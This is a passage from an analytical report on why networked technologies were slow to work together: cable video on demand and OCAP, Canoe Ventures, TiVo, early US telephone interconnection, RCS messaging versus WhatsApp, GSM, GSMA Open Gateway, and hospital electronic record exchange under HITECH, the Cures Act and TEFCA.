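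Time Warner's later record also supports the cost explanation. An executive who had worked on the Orlando network conceded in Next TV's *FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later* (2004) that the company could never have extended it economically. Yet by 2004, more than 1.4 million Time Warner Cable customers subscribed to video on demand. As in 1994, the company owned the cables and needed no other operator's consent, but the boxes and servers had become much cheaper.

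Kim argues that cost and demand explain only part of the failure. In this account, cable and telephone companies designed networks that they could control from the centre, while the internet let any user be a producer. Some of the Orlando developers also noticed this difference. As the web grew, outside producers preferred its open standards to writing programs for one company's closed system. A cheaper terminal would not have solved that problem, which the cable industry tried to solve jointly.

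### OpenCable

In 1997 the cable companies were heavily in debt and losing customers to satellite. They struggled to agree on a common plan for digital television, according to Moore and Koprince's *A Digital Television Ecosystem* (1999). That year CableLabs, their research organisation, launched OpenCable. The initiative's aims included promoting interactive services and creating a retail market for equipment (Cablefax, *OCAP starts getting real*). Its main product was the OpenCable Application Platform (OCAP), software that would let the same game or shopping service run on any participating operator's box.

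In 2006, after nine years of work, few operators had adopted OCAP. Next TV's *Cable's Blueprint for Interactivity* describes a classic case of excess inertia. Application makers did not want to write for OCAP until operators installed it, and operators hesitated to install it until they saw more applications. Time Warner Cable, Comcast and others then promised to introduce it in nine markets by the end of the year.

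Viewers could get the service without renting a box only if television manufacturers also adopted the platform. In 2003 the manufacturers and operators had agreed on the CableCARD, a security card that let a television or recorder bought in a shop unscramble cable channels. They left two-way services for later talks, so viewers could not use the card to order a film. In June 2007 the US communications regulator, the FCC, concluded that those talks were failing and asked for comments on competing proposals. The six largest operators and several manufacturers then agreed to use OCAP, since renamed tru2way. Sony had joined Panasonic, Samsung and LG by May 2008, when the Los Angeles Times wrote in *Two-way battle over; cable wins* (2008) that the box's functions "should have been built into TV sets years ago".

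Two years later, the FCC wrote in *Video Device Competition* (2010) that it was "not convinced" tru2way would create a retail market. The licence limited how a device could combine cable programmes with video from other sources, and the satellite companies, by then the second and third largest television providers, could not use the system at all. Since July 2007 cable operators had supplied 456,000 CableCARDs for devices bought in shops and 17.7 million boxes for rent, so shop-bought devices made up about 2.5% of the total. The industry's trade body accepted that "a fully competitive retail navigation device market has not yet developed", according to EE World.

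The operators stood to lose rental income averaging $8.22 a month per high-definition box, and they could set terms that manufacturers had to accept. That fits the account of an incumbent with a veto. But customers also had a good reason to rent, because the next change in cable technology might make an expensive television obsolete. The FCC's figures can't separate the two causes.

OCAP did find a use inside operators' own systems. According to Lightwave's *tru2way adapts and lives on*, it ended up in millions of rented boxes, and the Canadian operator Videotron used it to give customers the same interactive menus on boxes from several suppliers. The software evidently worked when one company could decide for every box on its network, but the plan to sell compatible televisions and boxes in shops failed, which is fairly good evidence that fragmentation was the problem.

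### Canoe Ventures

The six largest cable operators formed Canoe Ventures in 2008 to sell targeted and interactive advertising nationwide. Americans were spending $70 billion a year on television advertising, and none of the six could offer national reach alone.

In mid-2009 Canoe dropped its first product, which would have shown different adverts to different neighbourhoods. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Canoe suspends addressable ads* (2009) gave two reasons. On older cable systems, advertisers would have had to schedule adverts more than a week ahead, while channels usually settled their schedules the day before. Some Motorola receivers also needed an upgrade, and Canoe did not want to make its owners pay for it.

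The second product, which went on sale in 2010, let viewers press a button during an advert to receive a coupon or sample by post. It reached more than 25 million homes on eight channels. In February 2012 the owners closed it and dismissed 120 people, leaving about 30 to work on advertising in on-demand programmes. Multichannel News' *Canoe Abandons Interactive TV Ship* reported that the biggest advertisers found Canoe's reach too small and its campaigns too complicated. Tracey Scheppach, an advertising executive, told TVWeek that not everyone had been working together towards the same goal.

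Comcast, one of Canoe's six owners, also sold interactive advertising on its own network. By September 2011 its advertising arm had delivered more than 2.7 billion impressions, while Canoe had delivered 35.3 million interactive messages. This gap fits the explanation that the difficulty lay in coordinating six companies. But the two counts may not cover the same period or the same kinds of advert, so the ratio of more than 75 to 1 probably overstates the evidence for that explanation.

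Weak demand could also explain Canoe's failure. Its next chief executive, Joel Hassell, told SNL Kagan that Comcast and Time Warner Cable had put a lot of effort into preparing their systems, but that it was "kind of a difficult business model". Canoe's research, published days before the closure, found that 19% of adults under 50 accepted the offers on average. If that was typical, viewers were more willing to take part than advertisers were. But Canoe was selling to advertisers, so it had an incentive to publish a flattering figure.

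### TiVo and the companies it threatened

In 1999 the start-up TiVo introduced a digital video recorder, which could store programmes on a hard disk and skim through the commercials. TiVo needed television channels and cable and satellite companies to cooperate, but its product threatened all of them. *The Disruptor's Dilemma* (Ansari, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2015) follows the company to 2012 using archives and 31 interviews with its executives. One executive recalled that the head of a media company opened their first meeting by calling the recorder "a cancer on my business".

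TiVo tried to calm the industry by leaving out a button that would skip commercials entirely. Its rival Replay TV included one. Film studios sued Replay TV, which filed for bankruptcy in 2003. TiVo survived but still had trouble getting onto cable networks. Comcast began testing the recorder in 2000, then withdrew and introduced its own in 2003. It signed an agreement with TiVo in 2005, but a limited service took nearly two more years to appear. TiVo caused some of that delay because it could not or would not adapt its technology to Comcast's older systems.

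Viewers could get a recorder without waiting for the two companies to agree. By the end of 2004, Time Warner Cable alone had supplied more than 700,000. The incumbents could delay TiVo and copy its function, so their resistance probably affected who earned the money more than when people could record a programme.

TiVo's plan with Netflix went worse. In 2004 the two companies agreed to develop a service to send films over the internet to TiVo's boxes. The studios feared piracy and refused to license their films. Neither company could replicate those films, so the service stalled until 2008.

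### Streaming, and the length of the delay

Internet streaming let a film service reach homes without a cable operator's box or a place on its menus. In Germany, the telephone company Arcor had offered films on demand over the internet since December 2001 (Müßig 2002, *Premiere and Arcor Launch Video-on-Demand Pilot Project*). In the United States, Netflix was streaming to television sets through TiVo by 2008. The cable industry soon began streaming too. When its trade body opposed the FCC's plans for a new universal adapter, it pointed out that viewers could already get cable programmes through an app on internet-connected televisions and tablets (Cablefax, *NCTA to FCC Kill AllVid*).

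Streaming services avoided only some of the gatekeepers. They still needed the studios' consent, and their films often travelled over cables that the operators had upgraded. Time Warner Cable's chief technology officer, Mike LaJoie, called the Orlando network "the germination point" of the company's high-speed internet service.

Fragmentation plausibly delayed films on demand by zero to four years. Zero fits cable, where Time Warner could act alone and the price of equipment explains most of the wait. Four years is how long the studios held up TiVo and Netflix. That figure would be too high if home internet connections in 2004 were too slow for a popular service, or if settling the studios' worries about piracy would have taken just as long with a single large partner.

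Services that work on any television, such as shopping and games, were delayed by perhaps five years and at most about ten. Cheap boxes were on order by the end of the Orlando trial, so a common platform might have been practical from around 2000, while apps on internet-connected televisions became common only around 2010. OpenCable took nine years to develop, four more than Farrell's average for a formal standard. These estimates assume that enough people wanted the services, and GTE's 4,000 customers are a reason to doubt that.

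Deutsche Telekom's later record suggests that the true delays were towards the low end. It did not need other network operators to agree, yet *Microsoft IPTV in Germany* (Sutherland, 2006) reported that in March 2006 the company was only planning to bring interactive television to 50 German cities by the end of 2007. That was later than Time Warner Cable's films on demand and about the same time as OCAP.

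## Why did phone companies take so long to make their services work together?

For about 25 years from the 1890s, rival American telephone companies in the same city mostly refused to connect their networks, even though connecting them would have let customers reach more people. A century later, the world's mobile operators set out to replace the text message, and their new service took about 16 years to work between iPhones and Android phones. Europe's operators did much better with GSM, the digital mobile standard they chose in the 1980s.

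### Two telephones in Louisville

The Bell companies, led by AT&T, held a patent monopoly on the American telephone until 1894 and concentrated on cities. In 1895 only 3% of places with fewer than 2,500 people had an exchange, the switchboard that joins local calls (Mueller 1994, *Universal Service in Telephone History*). Thousands of independent companies then entered the business. Bell refused to connect with its direct rivals. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) shows that most independents did not want to connect with Bell either, because they hoped to replace it.

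Louisville, Kentucky, had two separate telephone exchanges. In 1910 a lawyer for the independent company counted the subscribers to each and found that 18% of the city's 16,263 subscribers paid for both. They included 25 of the 29 banks and trust companies, a quarter of the grocers and 9% of the homes with a telephone. Customers on either network could ring those banks, and anyone else could use a drugstore's telephone for free. The split was therefore a tolerable nuisance for most households, although they could not ring friends on the other network from home.

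Customers slowly moved to whichever local network was larger. Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent company in western New York, saw it both lose and gain customers this way. In Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers, Hubbell's company kept losing ground even after it advertised lower rates and installed faster automatic switching. In Jamestown, where it was the larger network, its share was growing. The quality of its service can't easily explain both results, so together they are good evidence of a network effect.

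In December 1913, to avoid an antitrust case, AT&T's vice-president Nathan Kingsbury promised the government that the company would stop buying competing exchanges and would open its long-distance lines to independents. The long-distance offer covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, although 95% of calls were shorter than that. It also added a surcharge of ten cents a call, and Bell's own customers still could not ring the independents. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted.

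The companies ended the split by merging. Bell took Buffalo and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown, which gave each side local monopolies. Voters and chambers of commerce generally supported such deals, and in 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let competing telephone companies combine with a regulator's approval. Some customers had to pay more for the convenience, and one telegraph company in Buffalo complained that its telephone bill would triple.

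### Did the rivalry help?

Mueller argues that phone companies' refusal to connect their networks spread the telephone faster. A company that ran a line to a remote village could use it to attract customers, because its rival's customers couldn't call the village. Connecting the networks would have shared that advantage with the rival. Each side therefore raced to cover the country.

Telephone use grew quickly in the United States, from 0.36 telephones per 100 people in 1895 to 8.8 in 1912. In Europe, where state monopolies were common, it grew from 0.25 to 0.7 over the same period. By 1920, 86% of Iowa's farms had a telephone. In 1961, seven large western European countries together still had fewer telephones per person than the United States had in 1920. Sweden, the only European country with much independent competition, had the most telephones per person in Europe.

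These comparisons are strong evidence that competition helped spread telephones but weaker evidence that the refusal to connect did, because they mostly compare competing companies with monopolies. A better test would compare rival networks that connected with rival networks that didn't, but few rivals connected. In 1913 only 13% of the American communities with a telephone exchange had rival exchanges, so many villages got their first telephone from a company with no local competitor. Other causes may also have mattered. In Mueller's own statistics, differences in farm values account for 29% of the variation between states in farm telephones, and the independents' share of the market accounts for 13%.

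The Louisville arrangement would have suited a service that people could duplicate cheaply, but a second telephone was a significant expense in 1910. A century later, people could add a second messaging app for free, which greatly affected the operators' plans.

### RCS, the planned successor to the text message

Rich Communication Services (RCS) is a standard for sending messages over a phone's data connection. It supports group chats, large photos and read receipts, and it works in the messaging app that comes with the phone. Ten operators and manufacturers, including AT&T, Orange, Telefónica, Nokia and Samsung, founded the project in 2007. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, took it over the next year. GSMA (2008) announced that more than 30 companies supported RCS and expected the first services to work across networks in mid-2009.

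Making phone services work together was a demanding case of joint adoption. An operator had to install or rent the servers, connect them to other operators' servers, and persuade phone manufacturers to include the software. Connecting every pair of 30 operators directly takes 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 links. Connecting them all to one hub takes 30, but somebody has to run the hub.

The RCS standard went through four releases without producing a commercial service, according to GSMA's *RCS and joyn*. In early 2011 Europe's five largest operators promoted a simpler version, sold as joyn. Operators then adopted it country by country. GSMA's *Evaluate RCS Today* (2013) ranks national markets by how far their operators had got, from looking at RCS "without any commitment" to round-table talks and then an agreement to launch. Operators launched versions that did not all work together, so in 2016 GSMA published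 a single list of features, the Universal Profile, to replace them. In early 2018 GSMA was still connecting networks to one another and counted 159 million monthly users.

In 2019 the four largest American operators, AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon, announced their own joint venture to launch a cross-carrier RCS messaging service on Android phones in 2020, according to Fierce Network's *Cross-carrier RCS JV effort shuts down*. They abandoned it in April 2021, as Shi (2021) reported in *American telcos have sounded another death knell for RCS*. A few weeks earlier, T-Mobile had chosen Google's messaging app for all its Android phones, and Droid Life's *Verizon, T-Mobile, AT&T Abandon Their Dumb RCS Plans* argued that the venture could not work after that. The article also speculated that the operators had only ever wanted a bargaining chip against Google, though the operators never said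 so.

Google began by helping the operators. In September 2015 it bought Jibe Mobile, which supplied RCS software to operators, and it then agreed to build a common RCS app with Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Vodafone and others (CCS Insight's *Google Teams Up for RCS* describes the plan). In June 2019 it stopped waiting for them and began to offer RCS from its own servers to Android users in Britain and France, whether or not their operator had installed it. By the end of 2020 Google had extended this to most of the world, which made it the hub.

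That left Apple, which had its own messaging service and held out until September 2024, when it added RCS to the iPhone with iOS 18. Apple also declined to use Google's encryption method and worked through the GSMA on a common one, according to MDWiki's *Rich Communication Services*. Encrypted messages between iPhones and Android phones began to arrive in May 2026. Users get them once their operator has enabled the feature (Sinclair, 2026, *iOS 26.5 brings E2EE for RCS*), so operators can still delay part of the service.

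People received about 3.2 billion RCS messages a day at the start of 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *The next big threat to RCS isn't another messaging app*), but coverage remains uneven. Japan's three big operators did not all support RCS messages between iPhones and Android phones until September 2026, when NTT Docomo joined the other two (石井, 2026, *日本国内「RCS」キャリア/OSの垣根を越えてついに実現*). Australian networks were still preparing for wider availability in November (Mitchell, 2026, *Kudosity opens RCS testing for Australian businesses*).

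RCS messaging from companies to their customers has done much worse than the industry hoped. In 2018 GSMA published a forecast that this market would be worth more than $74 billion by 2021. Keverenge reports that companies sent just over 20 billion such messages in 2025. Each would have had to bring in about $3.70 for the 2025 market to reach the size forecast for 2021.

### WhatsApp and iMessage went round the operators

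WhatsApp launched in 2009, the year the GSMA had expected the first RCS services. Its messages travelled over the operators' data networks, but the company needed no agreement with the operators, and its users needed only a phone number and an internet connection. Apple introduced iMessage in 2011 (Fleishman 2026, *Is your secure iMessage conversation actually secure?*). Apple wrote the phone's software and ran the servers, so it did not need the operators' agreement either.

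WhatsApp announced in February 2016 that it had reached a billion monthly users. RCS passed a billion in 2023, according to Wccftech (2025). WhatsApp had 3.3 billion monthly users in January 2026, according to *From "Sent" to "Seen, Clicked & Converted"* (2026) by TrustSignal, a messaging vendor. In 2020 WhatsApp's owner, Facebook, reported that the service carried about 100 billion messages a day, some 30 times as many as RCS carried more than five years later.

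Given these numbers, weak demand is a poor explanation for the slow start of RCS. People wanted group chats and photos, and they used whichever service offered them first. The technology's immaturity explains some of the delay, because four releases without a service suggest that the early design was too complicated. But a working version existed by 2011, and most of the wait after that came from needing each operator, and later Apple, to agree. The operators also earned money from ordinary text messages, so they had less reason to hurry, at least until the apps began to replace those messages.

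RCS reached most Android phones about 11 years late, and messages between Android phones and iPhones about 15 years late. People could get similar features much sooner, since a group of friends with smartphones could have moved to WhatsApp in 2009 or 2010. The delay mainly hurt people whose friends kept using text messages, as many Americans did.

The apps brought back the Louisville problem, since a WhatsApp user cannot write to someone who has only iMessage, but installing both is free and hardly anyone has to choose. The bypass also created new gatekeepers. Walker (2026) points out in *Survey reveals users overwhelmingly want RCS to work beyond Google Messages* that Google Messages is the only Android app that supports RCS. Android users who avoid Google's products therefore cannot use the industry's open standard.

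### How Europe agreed on GSM

Europe's first mobile networks, in the 1980s, used several incompatible analogue systems, so a phone bought in one country often didn't work in the next. For the digital networks that followed, the European Community required one standard, GSM. North American regulators let each operator choose among four standards (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003, *Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks*).

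European governments controlled the radio frequencies, and a directive of June 1987 told them to reserve the same band for the new system. An operator that preferred another technology would have had nowhere to use it. That September, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum that committed them to a launch in 1991, which removed much of the doubt about whether the others would adopt the system. Most of them were national monopolies that did not compete with one another, so unlike the internet providers in the 56K modem dispute, they had little to gain from choosing different technologies. They also had no digital customers to lose.

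RCS had almost none of these advantages. By 2008 operators in most countries were competing for the same customers and already sold a profitable messaging service. No government set a deadline, and an operator could ignore RCS without losing anything it needed.

The first GSM network opened in Finland in July 1991. By 1997 GSM had more than 80% of the world's digital subscribers, according to the International Telecommunication Union. GSM's wide use does not prove that the single standard made people buy phones sooner, and researchers have tried to measure that separately.

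Koski and Kretschmer's *Entry, standards and competition* (2005) compared countries and found that a single standard led to an earlier launch of digital mobile service and a faster spread afterwards. Countries that launch early may differ from latecomers in other ways, such as income. The study found that ignoring these differences could seriously distort the results and corrected for them, which makes its finding more convincing than a simple comparison of Europe with America.

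A rival explanation for Europe's growth is the move from analogue to digital. Gruber and Verboven, in *The diffusion of mobile telecommunication services in the European Union*, found that this move had a major effect because it brought much more capacity. Any digital standard, including the four in use in America, would have supplied some of that capacity. Americans also usually paid to receive calls as well as make them, which discouraged some people from having a mobile phone.

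Incompatibility also mattered less than it had in Louisville, because a customer of any American mobile network could call a customer of any other, even if the networks used different technologies. Different standards mainly meant that a phone might not work on another company's network, and that manufacturers made each model in smaller numbers. Europe's single standard probably sped up adoption there, but by less than the gap between the two continents suggests.

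Europe's choice had a drawback that these studies could not easily measure. If every operator uses the same technology, nobody tries the others. American operators could try CDMA, which lets many calls share the same frequencies by giving each its own code. Europe later chose a version of CDMA for its third-generation networks.

### Open Gateway and CAMARA

Mobile operators are now trying again to work together, this time by offering software developers common application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of commands that let one company's software use another's. A bank, for instance, may want to check whether a customer's number has just moved to a new SIM card, because thieves move numbers this way to intercept security codes. If each operator has its own commands, the bank must write separate software for each, and may decide that the check isn't worth the trouble.

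The GSMA launched Open Gateway in 2023 to get operators to offer the same APIs, using common definitions written by CAMARA, an open-source project. Open Gateway began with 21 operators (RCR Wireless' *API ambitions actualized* (2025)) and eight APIs. By February 2026, according to GSMA's *Open Gateway 1Q26 Update* (2026), 81 operator groups had signed up, which together ran 292 networks with 80% of the world's mobile connections.

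But fewer than a third of the networks had put any API on sale. The same update counts 280 commercial launches across 85 networks, or about three each. The 85 networks were in 50 national markets, 27 of which had reached what the GSMA calls full alignment. In the other 23, a bank could presumably still find that one operator supported a check and another did not. By March the count had risen to more than 300 launches in 65 markets, according to TelecomTV's *Network programmability APIs offer monetisation opportunity for telcos* (2026).

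GSMA's *From Ambition to Execution* credits the programme with "solving the long-standing fragmentation challenge", which is hard to reconcile with those figures. An operator can sign up without changing its network, so the 80% mostly measures goodwill. More than 30 companies also supported RCS in 2008, when none of them had an RCS service to sell.

Revenue has also been slow to arrive. In late 2024, GSMA Intelligence predicted in *Open Gateway State of the Market H2 2024* (2024) that 2025 would be the year of revenue and proof. In 2026 the GSMA moved the programme into two of its working groups, amid concern that the market for network APIs was growing more slowly than expected (TelcoTitans' *GSMA repositions Open Gateway programme after 'successful three years'*). The slow growth could mean that too few operators have launched the same APIs, or that developers don't much want them. Fraud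 checks are the most popular APIs, and the GSMA says operators are close to covering two thirds of mobile connections with them. If banks still don't buy these checks where they are available, weak demand will be the better explanation.

Developers increasingly reach the operators through middlemen, which connect to many networks and sell access through a single interface. GSMA Intelligence's *GSMA Open Gateway* (2026) calls this shift the most significant change of the previous six months. One middleman, Aduna, now covers every operator in the United States and has added NTT Docomo. Its role for APIs is roughly the one Google's servers played for RCS, but operators own part of Aduna, which is a joint venture between a group of them and the equipment maker Ericsson.

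## Why did hospitals buy electronic records but not share them?

American hospitals bought electronic records quickly once the government paid them to, but ten years later many still did not routinely share them. Keeping digital records and exchanging them are separate technologies. A hospital can install a record system on its own, and its staff benefit even if every other hospital uses paper. Exchange works only if other hospitals adopt it too, because a doctor can't look up a record that another hospital is unable or unwilling to supply.

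### What the government paid for

In 2008, 9.4% of American hospitals outside the federal system had electronic records. By 2015, 83.8% did, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. Congress had passed the HITECH Act in 2009 as part of the economic stimulus. The programme had cost more than $30 billion by 2018, according to *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*.

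The Act offered money to hospitals and doctors who installed certified software and showed "meaningful use" of it. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes three increasingly demanding stages, and a cut in public insurance payments from 2015 for clinicians who did not take part. To calculate a hospital's payment, Medicare started with $2 million, added $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in a year, and multiplied the total by roughly Medicare patients' share of the hospital's care. It paid the full amount in the first year, then three quarters, half and a quarter over the next three years. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a 40% Medicare share would have received about $1.5 million in the first year and $3.8 million over four years.

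Adoption was already rising, so the HITECH payments caused only part of the increase. In *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (2015), Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues studied independent hospitals, using a looser definition of an electronic record. Adoption at these hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, and the researchers estimated that it would have reached 67% without the Act. By that estimate, the payments caused about a third of the rise, and adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 anyway. Most of the money went to hospitals that would have bought the systems regardless, so each additional adoption cost $48 million.

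Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) found a larger effect in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*. They compared eligible hospitals with those the Act left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the others. The difference between these increases is 7.8 points a year, a little over half of the eligible hospitals' 14.2. The comparison is imperfect, since a psychiatric hospital may have less use for the same software, but both studies found that the payments brought adoption forward.

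The payments did much less to encourage hospitals to share records. In the first stage, a hospital had to try sending clinical information to another provider only once, and a failed test counted. In the second stage, it had to send information electronically for just over 10% of the patients it passed on to other providers. A hospital could therefore collect most of its money for work that didn't involve other providers.

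### How far exchange has come

Since 2014 the federal office ONC has tracked how many hospitals do each of four things with outside records at least sometimes. *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* gives these shares:

| | 2014 | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send records | 78% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| Receive them | 56% | 81% | 87% | 93% |
| Find them by searching | 48% | 75% | 84% | 94% |
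| Integrate them into their own system | 40% | 71% | 78% | 79% |

Nearly as many hospitals now find records as send them, but the share that integrate them has barely changed since 2022. If a hospital can find a record but not integrate it, the doctor has to read it as a separate document, and an allergy listed there won't set off a warning when the doctor prescribes the drug.

Only 43% of hospitals routinely did all four things in 2023, up from 29% in 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The share was 53% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 22% among independent ones. Common ownership may explain that gap, but money may too, since large hospitals also did better than small ones.

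Record sharing looks worse in *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, a national survey. Less than a third of family doctors often received outside information automatically in their own system, and even those who did frequently found it hard to locate or use. The researchers could not find any group of doctors with consistently good experiences whose methods others might copy. They suggest this is because each doctor depends on the systems of every other organisation that treats their patients.

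### Why the records stayed put

One hospital may store a blood test as "K 4.1" and another as "serum potassium, 4.1 mmol/L". A doctor knows these mean the same thing, but a computer can match them only if both hospitals use the same code for the test and the same unit. Common formats solve only part of this problem, because two systems can agree on where the diagnosis goes and still use different codes for it. Federal certification required a common language but let vendors implement it differently, according to *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies*.

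The receiving hospital also has to be sure that the record belongs to the right person. In 1998 Congress barred the health department from spending money on a national patient number, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban. Hospitals therefore match patients by name, date of birth and address, which can fail when somebody moves or marries.

Someone then has to pay for the connection. The hospital that sends a record pays part of the cost, while the benefit goes to the patient, the insurer and the next hospital. The next hospital may not want to avoid repeating a scan, because in much of American medicine it can charge for the repeat. Regional non-profit exchanges tried to spread the cost by connecting many hospitals to one hub, but they have struggled to support themselves. Only about a third of the exchanges in a 2025 survey covered their operating costs from members' fees alone, as Healthcare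 Innovation's *Survey* reports.

Hospitals and vendors can also gain by not sharing records. Patients can switch providers more easily when their records can move with them. *Asymmetric Interoperability as a Strategy Among Provider Group Health Information Exchange* argues that some medical groups want to make it easy for new patients to join and hard for existing ones to leave, which they can do by receiving records readily and sending few. The study found differences between family doctors' and specialists' groups that fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

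When a vendor makes it easy to exchange records among its own customers and hard to exchange them with anyone else, hospitals have a reason to buy its product. Epic's network, Care Everywhere, greatly increased sharing among hospitals that used Epic's software but left out the rest. Small and rural hospitals suffered most, since only 21% of the hospitals using Epic were rural. The same network effect kept rival telephone companies in Louisville from connecting, but a hospital, unlike a telephone customer, can't cheaply install a second system to reach the other network.

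### How common is information blocking?

American law calls it **information blocking** when a hospital, vendor or network interferes with the lawful exchange of health records. Until 2016 Congress had heard many anecdotes about it but had no measurements. *Information Blocking* (Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer, 2017) surveyed the leaders of organisations that carry records between hospitals. Sixty, or 57%, replied between October 2015 and January 2016.

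In a survey of health information exchanges (HIEs), half of respondents said that vendors routinely blocked information, and another 33% said that they did so occasionally. For hospitals and health systems, the figures were 25% and 34%. Healthcare Innovation's *Information Blocking is Routine and Fairly Widespread, Survey of HIEs Finds* (2017) lists the methods. Respondents said that vendors sold products with limited interoperability (49%), charged high fees unrelated to cost (47%) and obstructed outside access to standardised data (42%). Hospitals most often pressed other providers to adopt a particular system, and 22% of respondents said that hospitals shared information selectively to control where patients went.

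The respondents thought the motives were commercial, and 69% said short-term revenue routinely or occasionally motivated vendors. For hospitals, 47% named a stronger competitive position as a routine motive and 30% as an occasional one.

Sixty people is a small sample, although there were only about 105 to ask. More importantly, vendors' private networks compete with the respondents' own organisations, and a respondent whose connection fails can't easily tell whether the vendor was obstructing exchange or had poor software. Limited interoperability, the most common complaint, could result from either. The survey is therefore good evidence that exchange was often difficult, but weaker evidence about why.

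ONC's follow-up, *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges* (2021), had similar results. It reports that 55% of exchanges thought vendors blocked information at least sometimes, and 30% thought health systems did. The most common complaint was unreasonable charges, which 82% of exchanges saw sometimes or often. Exchanges reported more blocking in regions where more vendors competed. This may be because rivals withhold connections from one another, but a region with many vendors also has more kinds of software to connect.

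Blocking did harm during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Perspectives on Challenges and Opportunities for Interoperability* reports interviews in which regional exchanges in Ohio said they could not track the disease locally because other organisations withheld patients' addresses.

### The Cures Act, FHIR and TEFCA

Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. ONC then had to write the rules, including exceptions such as for privacy, and they did not take effect until April 2021. Vendors and networks can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and hospitals risk losing some Medicare money.

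The Act also led ONC to require a common technical method for sharing records. Older systems usually sent a patient's summary as one long document. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the health-data body HL7, divides a record into small units, such as one allergy or one prescription, each with a fixed structure. A program can then retrieve only the allergies and find the drug name in the same place each time. ONC required vendors of certified software to support FHIR by the end of 2022. By 2024, 70% of hospitals gave patients access to their records through FHIR-based apps, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. Patients can use these apps to move their own records when a hospital won't share them, but only 56% of hospitals let patients import records from elsewhere.

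The national exchange framework, TEFCA, connects existing networks under one set of legal and technical rules, so a hospital that joins one participating network can request records from members of all the others. It opened in December 2023. About 10 million records had been exchanged by January 2025 and nearly 500 million by February 2026, according to ONC's *TEFCA, America's National Interoperability Network, Reaches Nearly 500 Million Health Records Exchanged* (2026). In June 2026, HHS's *ONC Strengthens TEFCA One Billion Health Records Exchanged* announced that the total had passed a billion. HHS wrote that this growth took "less than one year", but by ONC's earlier figure it took about 17 months.

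Doctors may not have read all of the billion records exchanged. Membership in TEFCA is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC)* (2026) notes that 13% of hospitals surveyed in 2025 had not heard of it. Among 77 regional exchanges surveyed that year, only 22% had joined and 24% were unsure whether they would. ONC names lack of trust among participants as a barrier. A hospital that answers a request from a stranger needs to believe that the stranger is treating the patient.

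Reports of information blocking have fallen. The share of health information exchanges reporting at least one possible instance fell from more than 90% in 2019 to 71% in 2025, according to Olsen's *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (2026). Hospitals perceive much less blocking than exchanges do. In ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026), the share that noticed any possible blocking fell from 42% in 2021 to 19% in 2025, and the share that met an outright refusal by another provider fell from 26% to 6%. An exchange deals with many more organisations than a hospital does, so it has more chances to encounter one that blocks information.

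The new rules probably explain only part of this decline. The share of hospitals accusing other providers fell from 36% in 2021 to 12% in 2022, before the government had finalized any penalties for providers. Hospitals may have learned what the legal term covers and stopped applying it to ordinary technical problems. The share of hospitals making this accusation then rose from 9% in 2023 to 13% in 2025.

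Enforcement has been slow. By the end of March 2026, ONC had logged 1,792 possible claims in five years, according to its *Information Blocking Claims* (2026). Of these, 1,407 were against providers and 293 against certified vendors. Patients submitted 1,096, so many of the claims probably concern people trying to get their own records rather than hospitals trying to get each other's. By July the count had reached 2,279, so claims were arriving at about four times the earlier rate.

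In February 2026 ONC said it had begun sending letters to vendors about possible information blocking. The letters are not penalties but can lead to fines or the loss of certification, according to the Sequoia Project, the non-profit that coordinates TEFCA. That October the government finished a rule that relaxes certification requirements and, by its own estimate, saves $1.5 billion in compliance costs. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that the government put off proposed changes to the blocking rules.

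### England's central programme

The obvious remedy is to have one body decide for everyone, and England tried it. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT to give every National Health Service patient an electronic record that any hospital could open. Ministers divided the country into five regions and signed contracts worth about £6 billion with four suppliers to install standard systems in each region's hospitals.

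Accenture, one of the suppliers, left in 2006, and the government ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008. The software for the north and the Midlands was years late. In May 2011 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on detailed care records had not been value for money. In September the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. Two years later a parliamentary committee put the total cost at £9.8 billion, with some bills still to come.

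Health department officials signed the central contracts, but this did not give them control over hospitals. Hospitals had little say in choosing the systems, and many were becoming self-governing foundation trusts, which the department could not compel to take the software. The programme therefore still depended on hospitals jointly adopting systems they had not chosen.

Parts of the programme worked. By the end of 2007 every hospital trust in England had digital X-ray storage. A national network, electronic prescriptions and a central service that identifies patients by their NHS number all continued after the programme ended. Most of these did not change hospitals' own record systems. Hospital records remained so divided that patients in the focus groups described earlier were still carrying their care plans to the family doctor.

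### Denmark and Finland

In Denmark, by contrast, the health authorities set up MedCom in 1994, a small public organisation that agreed standard electronic messages for what doctors, hospitals and pharmacies sent each other most often, such as prescriptions, laboratory results and discharge letters. Doctors and hospitals went on buying different software, but MedCom tested whether each product could handle the messages. By around 2010 nearly all family doctors, hospitals and pharmacies used the standard messages. Every Dane also has one personal number, so matching records is easy.

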